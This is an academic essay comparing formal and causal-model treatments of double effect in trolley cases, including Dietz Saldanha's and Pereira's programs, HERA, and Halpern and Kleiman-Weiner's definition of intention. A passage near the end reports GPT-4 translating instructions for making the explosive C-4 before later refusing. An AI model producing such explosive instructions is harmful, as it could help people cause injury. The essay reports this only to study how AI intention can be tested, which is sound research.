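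Dietz Saldanha and colleagues read triple effect as forbidding only direct intentional kills, so the program prefers changing the switch in the loop case. But the printed rule for permissibility still contains the counterfactual question, and its answer is still no. They write that a "properly revised definition" would permit the change, but they don't give that definition. The positive verdict for triple effect in their table is therefore the output a finished program should give.

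The simplest revision would delete the counterfactual question and permit any action that the program ranks above doing nothing. This would produce the whole second row of the table, but it would also remove the only part of the program that represents a means. Triple effect would then allow an agent to use anyone's death for a good enough end, as long as some other event came between the act and the death. A better revision might keep a test for means and add an exception, but to express Kamm's view, the exception would need a basis other than directness.

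### Dropping the man with a switch

Pereira and Saptawijaya forbid an act if it puts the man in the trolley's path. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues forbid it if it kills him directly. Kamm forbids it if the agent acts in order to have him hit. All three rules permit the turn in the loop case and forbid the push in the footbridge case, so we cannot use those cases to distinguish between the rules.

In Drop Man, a switch drops the man onto the track. ACORDA rules out throwing the switch under double effect because a human stops the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not report a run under triple effect, and their printed constraint would not match the labels in the Drop Man model. Their criterion still clearly makes the act impermissible, because the man was not on the track until the agent's switch put him there. The counterfactual version gives the same verdict, since the trolley would not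 have hit the man if the agent had not dropped him.

In Dietz Saldanha and colleagues' approach, the verdict depends on when the man dies. If the programmer copies their footbridge model, throwing the switch immediately produces a dead body on the track. The death is then a direct effect, and triple effect forbids the act. If the programmer copies their switch model, throwing the switch only changes the situation on the track, and the trolley kills the man later. The death is then an indirect effect, and the act is permissible. The second model seems more natural because the story involves a switch and a trolley, with no mention of the fall being fatal.

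The criteria disagree in another way in Derek Parfit's version of the loop, where the diverted trolley presses a lever that drops a man onto the empty track. The table compares five cases. Verdicts in italics follow from the criteria. The others come from the programmers, except in the last column, where they come from Kamm's own account or Otsuka's report of it. The two middle columns use the directness criterion without the counterfactual question.

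| Case | Agent puts man in path | Direct kill, man dies on landing | Direct kill, trolley kills him | Kamm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Empty loop, agent shoves man on | forbids | *forbids* | *permits* | *forbids* |
| Footbridge | forbids | forbids | *permits* | forbids |
| Drop Man | *forbids* | *forbids* | *permits* | *forbids* |
| Empty loop, trolley presses lever | *forbids* | *permits* | *permits* | permits |

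Pereira and Saptawijaya's criterion differs from Kamm's only in Parfit's case. There, the agent's turn sets off the events that put the man on the track, so he is not already there in the sense their criterion requires for permission. One could read the criterion more narrowly, as forbidding only a further act by the agent after the turn. It would then permit Parfit's case, but it would have trouble forbidding Drop Man, where the agent performs just one act.

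Surprisingly, the second column matches Kamm's verdicts in every row, but this is because the programmer made landing on the track fatal, which has nothing to do with anyone's reasons for acting. If the programmer instead makes the trolley the cause of death, as it is in all five stories, the criterion permits every action, including the push from the footbridge.

Even the match in the second column disappears in Kamm's case of the extra push, where the diverted trolley will jump over the man unless the bystander pushes it harder. The trolley kills the man, who is already on the track, so both the criterion of directness and a rule against putting him there permit the push. Kamm forbids it because the only point of pushing harder is to make the trolley hit him. Pereira and Saptawijaya mention this case beside their own Loop-Push, in which the agent pushes the man instead of the trolley. Their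 counterfactual program could still classify the extra push as impermissible if the programmer had it test whether the man would have been hit without that push.

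## How do causal models classify it when they look for a means?

Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted their counterfactual test from Judea Pearl's work with structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others. As in their test, one can set a variable to a chosen value and recompute the variables that depend on it. The loop case needs only five variables, so one can work out by hand what a formal version of double effect implies about it.

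### The loop in five variables

Each variable is either true or false:

- **S**: the bystander throws the switch.
- **M**: the man is on the side track.
- **H**: the trolley hits the man. H = S and M.
- **D**: the man dies. D = H.
- **K**: the five die. K = (not S) or (not H).

The last equation describes the loop. The five die if the trolley stays on the main track or goes round the side track without hitting the man. If S and M are both true, the trolley hits the man, he dies, and the five live.

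The test for whether the hit is a means keeps S true and sets H to false, as if the trolley had passed through the man. K then becomes true and the five die, so the hit is a but-for cause of their rescue.

In the switch case, the side track leads away from the five, so K = not S, and setting H to false does not change K. In the footbridge case, P stands for pushing the man and M for his being on the bridge. H = (P and M), and K = not H, because only his body can stop the trolley. The man-in-front case needs a variable O for the heavy object on the track.

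| Case | When the five die | If H is set to false | If D is set to false but H stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | not S | they live | they live |
| Loop | (not S) or (not H) | they die | they live |
| Footbridge | not H | they die | they live |
| Man-in-front | (not S) or (not O) | they live | they live |

The third column separates means from side effects in the usual way. It would do the same for Ned's story, where the slowing of the train and the escape add two variables between H and K. Each variable follows from the one before, so the five still die if H is set to false. Berreby's rules, by contrast, treat a slowed train differently from a stopped one.

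All this depends on having a variable for the trolley hitting the one person. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) models the switch case with one variable, A, for pulling the lever and two for the outcomes. The five die if A is 0, and the one dies if A is 1. These equations fit the switch and loop cases equally well, and they also fit the footbridge case if A stands for the push. No test for means could distinguish the three cases using these equations alone.

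### The death or the collision?

In the last column of the table, the five live in every case, so the man's death is never a but-for cause of the rescue. A program that counts only deaths as bad therefore finds no harmful means in the loop, because the means is the hit, which it doesn't count as bad. For the same reason, it would also permit the push in the footbridge case.

This is the closeness problem as it arises in programming. Philosophers usually ask how finely an agent may describe what he intends. The man who pushes someone off the footbridge could say that he intended only to put something heavy in front of the trolley, and would have been glad to see his victim get up afterwards. The 2015 journal article *The Doctrine of Double Effect* says that parts of an action plan can have a felt "closeness" that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to state precisely.

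The same excuse is available in cases the doctrine was meant to condemn, so if it worked, the doctrine would forbid very little. Foot's surgeon needs the visitor's organs, not his death, and the five patients would recover just as well if the visitor could somehow live without them. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, illustrates the doctrine with the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. The terror bomber could likewise say that he only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead.

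One can avoid this by counting the collision as bad too, or by treating the collision and the death as a single event, but one can go too far in this direction. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney discuss a trolley case with one person on each track. They assign no negative value to pulling the lever, so their rule about the intrinsic value of acts permits it, although many textbooks claim that such a rule forbids it. They note that a programmer could get the textbook answer by making the pull itself bad, which would suit someone who thinks that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. But if the pull itself were bad, double effect would forbid turning the trolley even in the switch case, because it requires the act itself to be good or indifferent.

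All the verdicts in the next table are derived from the rule that an act is impermissible if it is bad in itself or if one of its bad effects is a but-for cause of the good one.

| What counts as bad | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the death | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Also the collision, or the removal of organs | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
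| Also the act that leads to the death | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The loop and the footbridge get the same verdict in every row. Saying that the bystander intends the collision and not the death is therefore not enough to permit the turn and forbid the push. If this excuses the bystander, it also excuses the person who pushes, since the death follows from the collision in the same way in both cases. One could count the collision as bad only on the footbridge, but that would need a separate justification, which would then be the reason the verdicts differ.

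The middle row seems the most sensible, though still a little crude. Sarmiento and colleagues mention a trolley case in which a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley is diverted. If he shot the man on the looping track, the body would still stop the trolley, and few people would object to saving five lives by letting a trolley hit a corpse. The bad part is hitting a living person. A more careful model would have a variable for that, but in the ordinary loop it would always equal H.

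### Double effect as a formula

Martin Mose Bentzen brought double effect into this kind of model in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). His models contain actions, causes, intentions and utilities, so one can decide whether an act is permissible by checking whether a formula is true. He applied the method to a robot dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied.

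In a companion abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) explains that he represents an agent's intentions as a set of consequences. In most civilian settings he prefers a rule stricter than double effect, under which a robot should make things better for most of the people involved without making them worse for anyone. That rule would forbid turning the trolley in both the switch case and the loop case. He suggests that robots in disasters or war might need double effect.

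A year later Bentzen and two colleagues described a software library, HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), that can judge the same situation by several moral principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call their descriptions of situations causal agency models. The programmer supplies the possible actions, their consequences and the equations that connect them. The programmer also lists what the agent intends by each action, and gives every action and consequence a positive, negative or zero value. An action satisfies double effect if five conditions hold:

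1. The action does not have a negative value.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative value.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive value.
4. No consequence with a negative value is a means to one with a positive value.
5. The values of the consequences add up to more than zero.

The fourth condition is this formula:

$$\bigwedge_{i,j}\neg\big(c_i \rightsquigarrow c_j \;\land\; u(c_i)<0 \;\land\; u(c_j)>0\big)$$

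Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are any two consequences of the action, $u$ gives their values, and the arrow means "is a but-for cause of". The formula rules out any pair in which something bad was necessary for something good. A consequence of the action is anything that would not have happened without it. The printed definition mentions only variables that are true, but the program's result for the switch case also requires negated variables, because the good effect there is that the five do *not* die.

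### Three reported cases and a derived one

Lindner and colleagues report results for the switch case and two others. In one of the others, a care robot tells the unmotivated Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he does his exercises. He believes the lie, exercises, and becomes healthy. The false belief has a value of −1 and his health a value of +5. But he would not have become healthy without the false belief, so the fourth condition fails and HERA classifies the lie as impermissible.

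In the other, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA permits this because he would drown anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. Of the three cases, this is the most like pushing a man off a footbridge, but it does not test the same thing. The man's weight endangers the others, and they would be safe if he vanished, so by Thomson's test the crew are not using him.

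*Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, by Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, adds a pregnancy case with the same structure as the switch case and a hijacked aeroplane case with the same structure as the boat case. Neither publication runs the loop or footbridge case, so HERA's verdicts on them have to be derived.

For the loop, take the five-variable model and keep the values that Lindner and colleagues use for the switch case, −1 for the death of the one and +5 for the survival of the five. The bystander intends to throw the switch and to save the five. The first three conditions hold, and so does the fifth, because the values add up to 4. The fourth depends on the value of the hit:

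- If the hit has the value 0, the only bad consequence is the death, which is not a but-for cause of the rescue. HERA permits the turn.
- If the hit has the value −1, a bad consequence is a but-for cause of the rescue, and HERA forbids the turn. The total is still positive, at 3.

The footbridge case gives the same pair of answers. In their trolley model, Lindner and colleagues chose values that reflect the number of deaths, which suggests a value of 0 for the hit. But they gave a false belief a negative value, and being hit by a trolley is surely at least as bad. The lie also has the same structure as the loop, since the act causes something bad, which then causes something good. Treating the two cases alike would mean forbidding the turn.

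Closeness can cause trouble with the lie too. If the programmer gave the false belief the value 0 and added a further consequence, that the robot has wronged Mr Smith, with the value −1, HERA would permit the lie, because that consequence contributes nothing to his health.

Lindner and Möllney added a feature to HERA that looks for the smallest sets of facts that are enough to settle a verdict, which can at least show where such a choice matters. For the loop, with the hit marked as bad, one such set would contain the facts that the hit is bad, that the survival of the five is good, and that the hit causes their survival. Someone who disagreed with the verdict could see which of these to question.

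On Thomson's own track, the five and the one shield each other, so a full model would need one equation in which the man's being hit depends on whether the five are hit, and another in which the reverse is true. The HERA definitions of 2017 exclude models with this kind of circular dependence. Lindner and Möllney require only that there be no circle once the agent has chosen an action. Thomson's layout meets that requirement because the fate of the five depends on the man if the trolley turns, and his fate depends on them if it goes straight. The five-variable model avoids the circle by assuming that the five are on the track.

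### Writing the intentions by hand

HERA takes the agent's intentions as input rather than working them out. For the switch case, Lindner and colleagues list throwing the switch and the five not dying as intended, and the derivation above uses the same list for the loop. Otsuka and Liao would add the trolley hitting the one person, and Kamm would leave it off.

In HERA, this disagreement does not affect the verdict. If the hit has the value 0, adding it to the list breaks no condition. If it has a negative value, adding it makes the second condition fail, but the fourth has already failed.

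A programmer who wanted Kamm's verdicts could delete the fourth condition, mark the hit as bad, and put it on the pusher's list but not the bystander's. HERA would then permit the turn and forbid the push. But the different verdicts would come entirely from the two lists, and the equations don't determine what goes on them.

Another way to get the same verdicts is to count only deaths as bad consequences and give pushing a person a negative value in itself. The push would then fail the first condition, while the turn would pass all five. This just adds the rule "never push a person" to HERA, so HERA would also permit the act in Drop Man.

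The HERA library also has a principle that leaves intention out, called the "Do No Instrumental Harm Principle." *Machine Ethics Part II*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, lists it separately from double effect and classifies it as consequentialist. Its name suggests that it tests only for harmful means.

### Harming a person or affecting one

HERA also covers the Kantian principle that Thomson originally targeted. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) formalizes one version of it. Its models record each action's goals and which people each action or consequence affects, positively or negatively. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Everyone the action treats as a means must also be treated as an end.

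They offer two readings of "treated as a means":

- **Reading 1.** The action, or something it causes, affects the person and is a but-for cause of one of the agent's goals.
- **Reading 2.** The action, or something it causes, affects the person, whether or not this helps the agent to reach a goal.

Bentzen and Lindner report that turning the trolley in the switch case is permissible under Reading 1 and impermissible under Reading 2. They think Reading 1 is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

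The loop verdict again has to be derived. The bystander's goal is for the five to survive, which does not benefit the man on the side track, so the bystander does not treat him as an end. Reading 2 forbids the turn, as it does in the switch case, because the man's death affects him. If the hit affects him, Reading 1 forbids the turn in the loop but permits it in the switch case, a combination Thomson thought must be wrong.

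Reading 1 handles the problem of closeness better than HERA's version of double effect does. It requires only that the collision affect the man, which it clearly does, and not that the collision be bad apart from the death that follows. Quinn's version of double effect has a similar advantage because it is based on the victim's involvement.

But a programmer could still leave the hit out of the list of things that affect the man. If the list contained only his death and, on the footbridge, the push, Reading 1 would permit the turn and forbid the push, because the push affects him and brings about the rescue. Kamm wants this combination, but it requires the programmer to count being pushed, but not being hit by a trolley, as something that affects the man.

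The broad notion of affecting someone also rules out acts that seem harmless. In one of Bentzen and Lindner's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Both readings forbid this unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. But they permit amputating a leg to save the patient's life, because the patient benefits from the goal. Bentzen and Lindner remark that double effect, strictly speaking, never allows a negative means.

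The definition of treating someone as an end has a loophole too. It requires a goal that would be good for the person, but it does not require that the goal come about. A programmer could therefore list the man's survival as a second goal of turning the trolley, and the turn would become permissible even though it kills him. Kamm's bystander, who throws the switch and then runs to pull the man off the track, does have that goal. However, in their informal explanation, Bentzen and Lindner describe goals as consequences of the action, which would rule out counting the man's survival as a goal when the rescue fails.

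### Does the turn help the five by itself?

HERA gives each moral principle its own formula. Rothfus (2024), in *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, instead treats consequentialist theories and those inspired by double effect as sharing a decision rule but disagreeing over its inputs. He represents trolley problems as structural causal models with suitable additions. One can likewise ask what a model of the loop would have to contain for a rule to give Kamm's verdicts.

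Kamm claims that turning the trolley does something for the five apart from causing the hit. The five-variable model already contains something similar, which might help her. In the loop, K = (not S) or (not H), so throwing the switch affects the five both directly and through the hit. With H held at true, the five live if the trolley leaves the main track and die if it stays there. On the footbridge, K = not H, so the push makes no further difference once H is fixed.

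The model also reflects Otsuka's objection. If we hold H (the hit) at false, the five die whether or not the bystander throws the switch, so the turn helps them directly only if the hit also occurs.

The facts of the case also don't force a programmer to include the direct effect in the model. The programmer could write K = not H for the loop, as for the footbridge. This gives the same result as the equation with the direct effect whether or not the bystander acts, and also when S is kept true and H is set to false. The two equations disagree only if the trolley hits the man on the side track without leaving the main track, which is impossible.

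Even if a programmer includes it, Kamm's account requires more. In her Tractor Case, hitting the man stops a separate tractor headed for the five. The five die if the trolley stays on course or if the man is not hit, so the equation for their deaths is the same as in the loop. Any rule that permits turning the trolley in the loop because of the turn's direct effect will therefore also permit turning it in the Tractor Case, where Kamm doubts that doing so is permissible.

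A further variable, R, for the second threat to the five would separate the two cases:

$$K = (\text{not } S)\ \text{or}\ (R\ \text{and not } H)$$

In the loop, R = S, because the trolley comes round at the five only if the bystander turns it. In the Tractor Case, R is true whatever he does. A program could permit a harmful means only when it removes a threat that the act created. That rule would permit the turn in the loop and forbid it in the Tractor Case. It would also forbid the push, because the trolley was already heading for the five. It would match Kamm's judgments about Wagon and Parfit's empty loop, where the second threat likewise exists only because of the turn.

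This rule matches her verdicts better than a rule against direct killing does, and a program could apply it without a list of intentions. But Otsuka would not count the returning trolley as a second threat, and the rule is hard to justify in its own right. It lets the bystander use a man's body to stop a danger only if the bystander created that danger.

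## What do causal models that infer the agent's intention say?

In HERA, a programmer must list what the agent intends. Other causal models infer these intentions from the agent's options and how much it valued each result. Their published result for the loop is that the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend to kill him. But the best-known definition of intention gives this result for only one of two sets of equations that describe the same tracks.

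### Getting the result for free

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner give their definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing *a* if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions. The first is

$$\sum_{(M,\vec u)\in\mathcal K}\Pr(M,\vec u)\,\mathbf u\big(w_{M,A\leftarrow a,\vec u}\big)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in REF(a)}\sum_{(M,\vec u)\in\mathcal K}\Pr(M,\vec u)\,\mathbf u\big(w_{M,(A\leftarrow a',\,\vec O'\leftarrow\vec o'_{A\leftarrow a}),\vec u}\big)$$

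The second is that no smaller set taken from O′ also satisfies this inequality.

Here M is a causal model, u⃗ its background conditions, and 𝒦 the set of combinations of the two that the agent considers possible. The bold **u** is the agent's utility for the resulting world *w*, and REF(*a*) is the set of other acts compared with *a*. The left side is the expected utility of doing *a*. On the right, the agent does something else, but the variables in O′ keep the values that *a* would have given them.

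Suppose the results in O′ would happen whatever the agent did. If some other option would then be at least as good as the act, those results were the agent's reason for acting.

The definition uses a set because an agent can have two reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Someone who turns the trolley would still turn it if only the survival of the five were guaranteed, or only the bomber's death. He loses his reason to act only when both are guaranteed, so he intends both. The second condition excludes side effects, which one could otherwise add to any set that already worked.

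Under a further definition, an agent who intends to affect a variable intends only the best value he thinks it could take. For example, a surgeon who loses a patient in a risky lung operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. In the loop case the hit is certain, so this definition doesn't change the result.

### The sums for the loop

In the five-variable model of the loop, S stands for throwing the switch, H for the trolley hitting the man, and K for the deaths of the five. If each death counts as −1, turning the trolley is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5.

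Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce their definition with a simpler idea, that an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. This is the counterfactual test that Kamm rejects. Applying it means holding H at false, the value it has if the bystander does nothing. In the switch case, no one would then die if he turned the trolley, so he still has reason to turn it and does not intend the hit. In the loop, five people would die whether or not he turned it, so he would have no reason to turn it, which means he intends the hit.

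The formal definition works the other way round. It holds H at *true*, the value it has if he turns the trolley, and compares turning with doing nothing. The figures in this table follow from the equations:

| Case | When the five die | The act | The act, without the hit | Doing nothing, with the hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | not S | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Loop, turn helps directly | (not S) or (not H) | −1 | −5 | −6 |
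| Loop, only the hit helps | not H | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Footbridge | not H | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Man-in-front | (not S) or (not O) | −1 | 0 | −6 |

Under the counterfactual test, the agent intends the hit if the value in the fourth column is −5 or worse. Under the formal definition, he intends it if the value in the last column is −1 or better. The tests disagree only on the second row, where the hit is intended under the counterfactual test but not under the formal definition.

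The verdict Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report comes from the third row. Their loop model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man, one for his death and one for the trolley stopping before it reaches the five. The last two equal the first. The bystander therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both the hit and the death, he intends the death too. They think this is appropriate for someone who cannot even imagine the hit without the death. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

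The result depends on the model even more than their example suggests. The formal definition holds the hit fixed while the bystander does nothing, so its result depends on a combination that cannot occur, and this is the only combination on which the two loop equations differ. In the switch case, the usual equation, K = not S, implies that the five die in this situation. It is hard to see why extra track behind the man should save them.

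The formal definition does not separate the loop case from the switch case if we treat the impossible combination, in which the trolley hits the man and also kills someone else, the same way in both. One could reply that hitting the man stops the trolley, so it cannot kill anyone else. But a heavy enough man would also stop it on the ordinary spur, and the bystander would then intend the hit in the switch case. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because a trolley can go down the side track and miss the man.

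### Reading intentions off a choice

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how ordinary people infer an agent's intentions. It uses influence diagrams, which are causal models with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values. A program finds the best policy and the best result the agent could foresee from it, then removes nodes from the diagram. If removing a node changes the best policy, the agent intended the result that the node represents. As in the 2018 definition, only the smallest sets of nodes count.

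Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the agent in the loop case intends the hit but not the killing. If removing a node means the event does not happen, their method is the counterfactual test again, and both loop equations give the same answer.

Observers rarely know what an agent wants, so the model starts by assigning probabilities to possibilities such as that he wishes someone dead or thinks loved ones matter more than strangers. It updates these probabilities when he throws the switch. If he turns the trolley away from two strangers and onto his own brother, he may be admirably impartial, or he may have wanted to kill his brother.

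In the experiment, 100 people recruited online judged 11 layouts of the ordinary switch case, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. They said whether throwing the switch was permissible, and whether the agent threw it to kill the people on the side track or to avoid killing those on the main one. In every layout, they were more inclined to say that he acted to save than to kill. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95.

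None of the 11 layouts was a loop. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on John Mikhail's finding that people judge the turn less permissible there than in the switch case. Their formula for permissibility makes it possible to check the size of the drop as well:

$$\text{permissibility}=0.8\,P_{\text{intention}}+0.2\,P_{\text{lives}}$$

With the model's parameters, the formula's first term is about 0.89 if the agent certainly intended no harm and about 0.01 if he certainly did. The second term is about 0.77 when one person dies and five live. Together they give at most 87% approval in the switch case and, if being hit counts as harm, about 16% in the loop. Among Hauser's website visitors, 89% approved in the switch case and 56% in the loop. If only killing counts as harm, the formula predicts no drop in approval between the two cases.

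Under one reading of "harm", the model correctly predicts a drop, but the predicted drop is more than twice as large as the one in Hauser's data. The model's close fit to the 11 layouts is good evidence about how people weigh numbers and relatives, but hardly any evidence about how they treat means and side effects, because killing the people on the side track doesn't help save anyone in any of those layouts.

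### From agents on paper to trained systems

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapt the 2018 definition to machine-learning systems, but object to the step that picks the best possible value. In their example, an app earns utility whenever its user is watching, and this is most certain to happen if the user falls asleep with the app running. The app cannot make the user fall asleep, yet under the 2018 definition it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

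Their replacement attaches intentions to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The loop case has only one set of circumstances and one certain outcome, so their inequality reduces to the earlier one and gives the same pair of answers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games (2023)*, which restates the 2018 definition for settings with several agents, keeps the inequality, so it has the same ambiguity.

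Ward and colleagues offer a quicker check that uses the causal diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a causal path from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. This rules out many outcomes, but not the trolley hitting the man in the switch case, because the hit leads to his death, which the bystander cares about. Telling the switch case from the loop case therefore requires the equations.

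They also say that their definition satisfies Hal Ashton's requirement that an agent who intends a final result also intends any intermediate results it must bring about first. The loop with the direct effect seems to be a counterexample. The bystander intends the rescue, and the rescue requires hitting the man, but under their definition he does not intend to hit him. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee. If somebody guaranteed the coffee beans, the robot could skip getting them and go straight to the espresso machine. The bystander has no step to skip, because one movement of the switch both takes the trolley off the main track and sends it into the man.

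*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the requirement by holding that an observer who labels certain outcomes as the agent's ends must, to be consistent, also label the steps necessary to reach them as intended. By this rule, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the person on the loop, whichever equation the programmer writes.

Two other definitions are less helpful. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) calls an effect intended if the action would not have happened had the effect not been intended. Kamm and Otsuka could both accept this definition and still disagree about whether the hit is intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) widens the 2018 definition to include side effects the agent foresees. A double-effect program using this wider definition would forbid turning the trolley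 even in the switch case.

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version for systems whose goals are unknown, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then changes its behaviour. One game-playing agent was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers put a coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. GPT-4, instructed to make a user say "banana", stopped steering the conversation once the user had said it.

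However, a guarantee can have unintended effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn the recipe. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have supplied information that GPT-4 had missed, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

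The difficulty is worse with trolleys. If a system is told that the trolley will hit the man on the side track whatever it does, it might reasonably infer that someone else will throw the switch, and so do nothing itself, in both the switch case and the loop. If it is told instead that some other vehicle will hit him, it still has to turn the trolley in both cases. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines the test as whether the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed regardless, which leaves open which guarantee to imagine. Taking the man off the track is a better experiment, because a system that wants to save the five should then turn the trolley in the switch case but not in the loop.

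### The party, with prices

The counterfactual test cannot express Kamm's claim that someone may act because an effect will occur without aiming at it. The formal definition captures this claim better. Suppose Kamm's host values the fun of a party at 3 and an uncleared mess at −5. If her guests feel indebted, they clean up, and the party is worth 3 to her. Without their indebtedness it is worth −2, so she would rather give no party, which is worth 0. By the counterfactual test, she therefore intends them to feel indebted.

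To test whether the host intends her friends' indebtedness, the formal definition supposes that they would feel indebted even if she gave no party. Their indebtedness without a party is worth nothing to her, which is less than the 3 she gets from giving one. By this definition she does not intend the indebtedness, which is also Kamm's view.

If the loop equation includes the direct effect, the same definition yields her answer for the loop and still makes the push from the footbridge impermissible. It can also distinguish the loop from her Tractor Case if the model has a variable for the trolley hitting the five from the front. In the loop, if that collision were guaranteed not to happen, the bystander could leave the switch alone, since the trolley would never come round. In the Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, so he could leave the switch alone only if it were also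 guaranteed that the trolley would hit the man. He therefore intends the trolley to hit the man in the Tractor Case but not in the loop.

The model also handles Kamm's extra push case. The bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley gently so that it jumps over the man, or turn it hard so that it hits him. If the trolley were guaranteed to hit the man either way, the gentle turn would be as good as the hard one. Someone who turns it hard therefore intends the hit, as long as the gentle turn is among the options in REF.

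These matches are impressive, but another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples is a reason for caution. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1. Good grades are worth 10 to her and lead to a job, also worth 10. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and by the definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this as the wrong answer and fix it by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. In the loop, guaranteeing that the trolley leaves the main track also guarantees the hit. The definition may therefore exclude the hit from the bystander's intentions because it selects the smallest set, and not because he has no use for the hit.

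### What if the man steps off the track?

Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, treats the counterfactual test as useful but incomplete. Her version is subtler than the one in the table because losing an effect need only give the agent *some* reason not to act, even if other reasons outweigh it. She adds a second question to distinguish acting because of an effect from acting in order to produce it. For bombers much like the one who attacks the munitions plant, the question is whether they would do anything further to kill the civilians if the raid turned out to spare them and killing them were easy, free of risk and undetectable. If they would not, they did not intend the deaths.

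A program can represent this with a second decision. After the bystander turns the trolley and the man steps off the track, the bystander can push him back or let the trolley run on. Influence diagrams can handle plans with several decisions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a plan in which an agent turns a trolley away from one person and towards five, intending to throw another switch that will send it down an empty siding. An observer who considered only the first switch would badly misjudge the agent.

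If each death has a utility of −1, the bystander pushes the man back onto the track, because −1 is better than −5. With other utilities, a bystander who turns the trolley will still push the man back, so long as he cares only about who is hit and who dies. He turned the trolley because he preferred the man being hit to the five being killed, and when the man steps off the track, the bystander faces the same choice again. A bystander who would turn the trolley but not push the man back must therefore object to the push itself.

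We can give the agent that objection by assigning the push a penalty greater than the loss of four lives. He then passes Kamm's test, but only because he objects to pushing, which doesn't show why he threw the switch. Liao made much the same reply to Kamm's appeal to Bratman.

Kamm's other bystander, who turns the trolley and then runs to pull the man clear, is harder still to model. If the rescue succeeds with probability *p*, his plan is worth

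$$-5p-(1-p)=-1-4p$$

Turning the trolley and standing still is worth −1. If standing still is one of the alternatives, another option is better even before any outcome is guaranteed, so the formal definition assigns the agent no intentions, not even the intention to save the five. To treat the agent as rational, the programmer has to assign value to trying to rescue the man, apart from the result.

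These models lack a record of the agent's reasons that is separate from how it ranks outcomes. A planner could keep one by marking each expected effect as something to achieve or something to rely on, and looking for new ways to secure only the effects it is meant to achieve. If the hit were marked as something to rely on, the planner would turn the trolley but would not look for another way to hit the man if he stepped away. But the programmer would have to choose the mark before the trolley moved, and Kamm and Otsuka would disagree about which to choose.

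## Does the right answer on the loop case show that a system tracks intention?

Researchers have based programs and definitions on at least five criteria that apply to the loop case, and only one of them refers to what the agent's choice depended on. Each of the first four criteria in the table forbids any act that fits its description, and the last permits whatever leaves the fewest people dead. Plain type marks a verdict researchers have reported for a program using the criterion, and italics mark one that only follows from the criterion. In the last column, the looping track starts out empty, and the agent turns the trolley and then shoves a man onto the track.

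| Criterion | Switch | Man-in-front | Loop | Footbridge | Loop with added shove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rescue needs the harm | permits | permits | forbids | forbids | *forbids* |
| The agent puts the man in the trolley's path | *permits* | *permits* | permits | forbids | forbids |
| The harm is a direct effect of the act | permits | *permits* | permits | forbids | *forbids* |
| The agent's choice depended on the harm | *permits* | *permits* | *forbids* | *forbids* | *forbids* |
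| Fewest deaths | permits | *permits* | permits | permits | *permits* |

The third row follows the model of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, in which a man thrown onto the track dies on landing. The fourth row is all in italics because researchers have used its criterion to report what the agent in the loop intends, or to predict how many people will approve in the switch case, but not to give yes-or-no verdicts.

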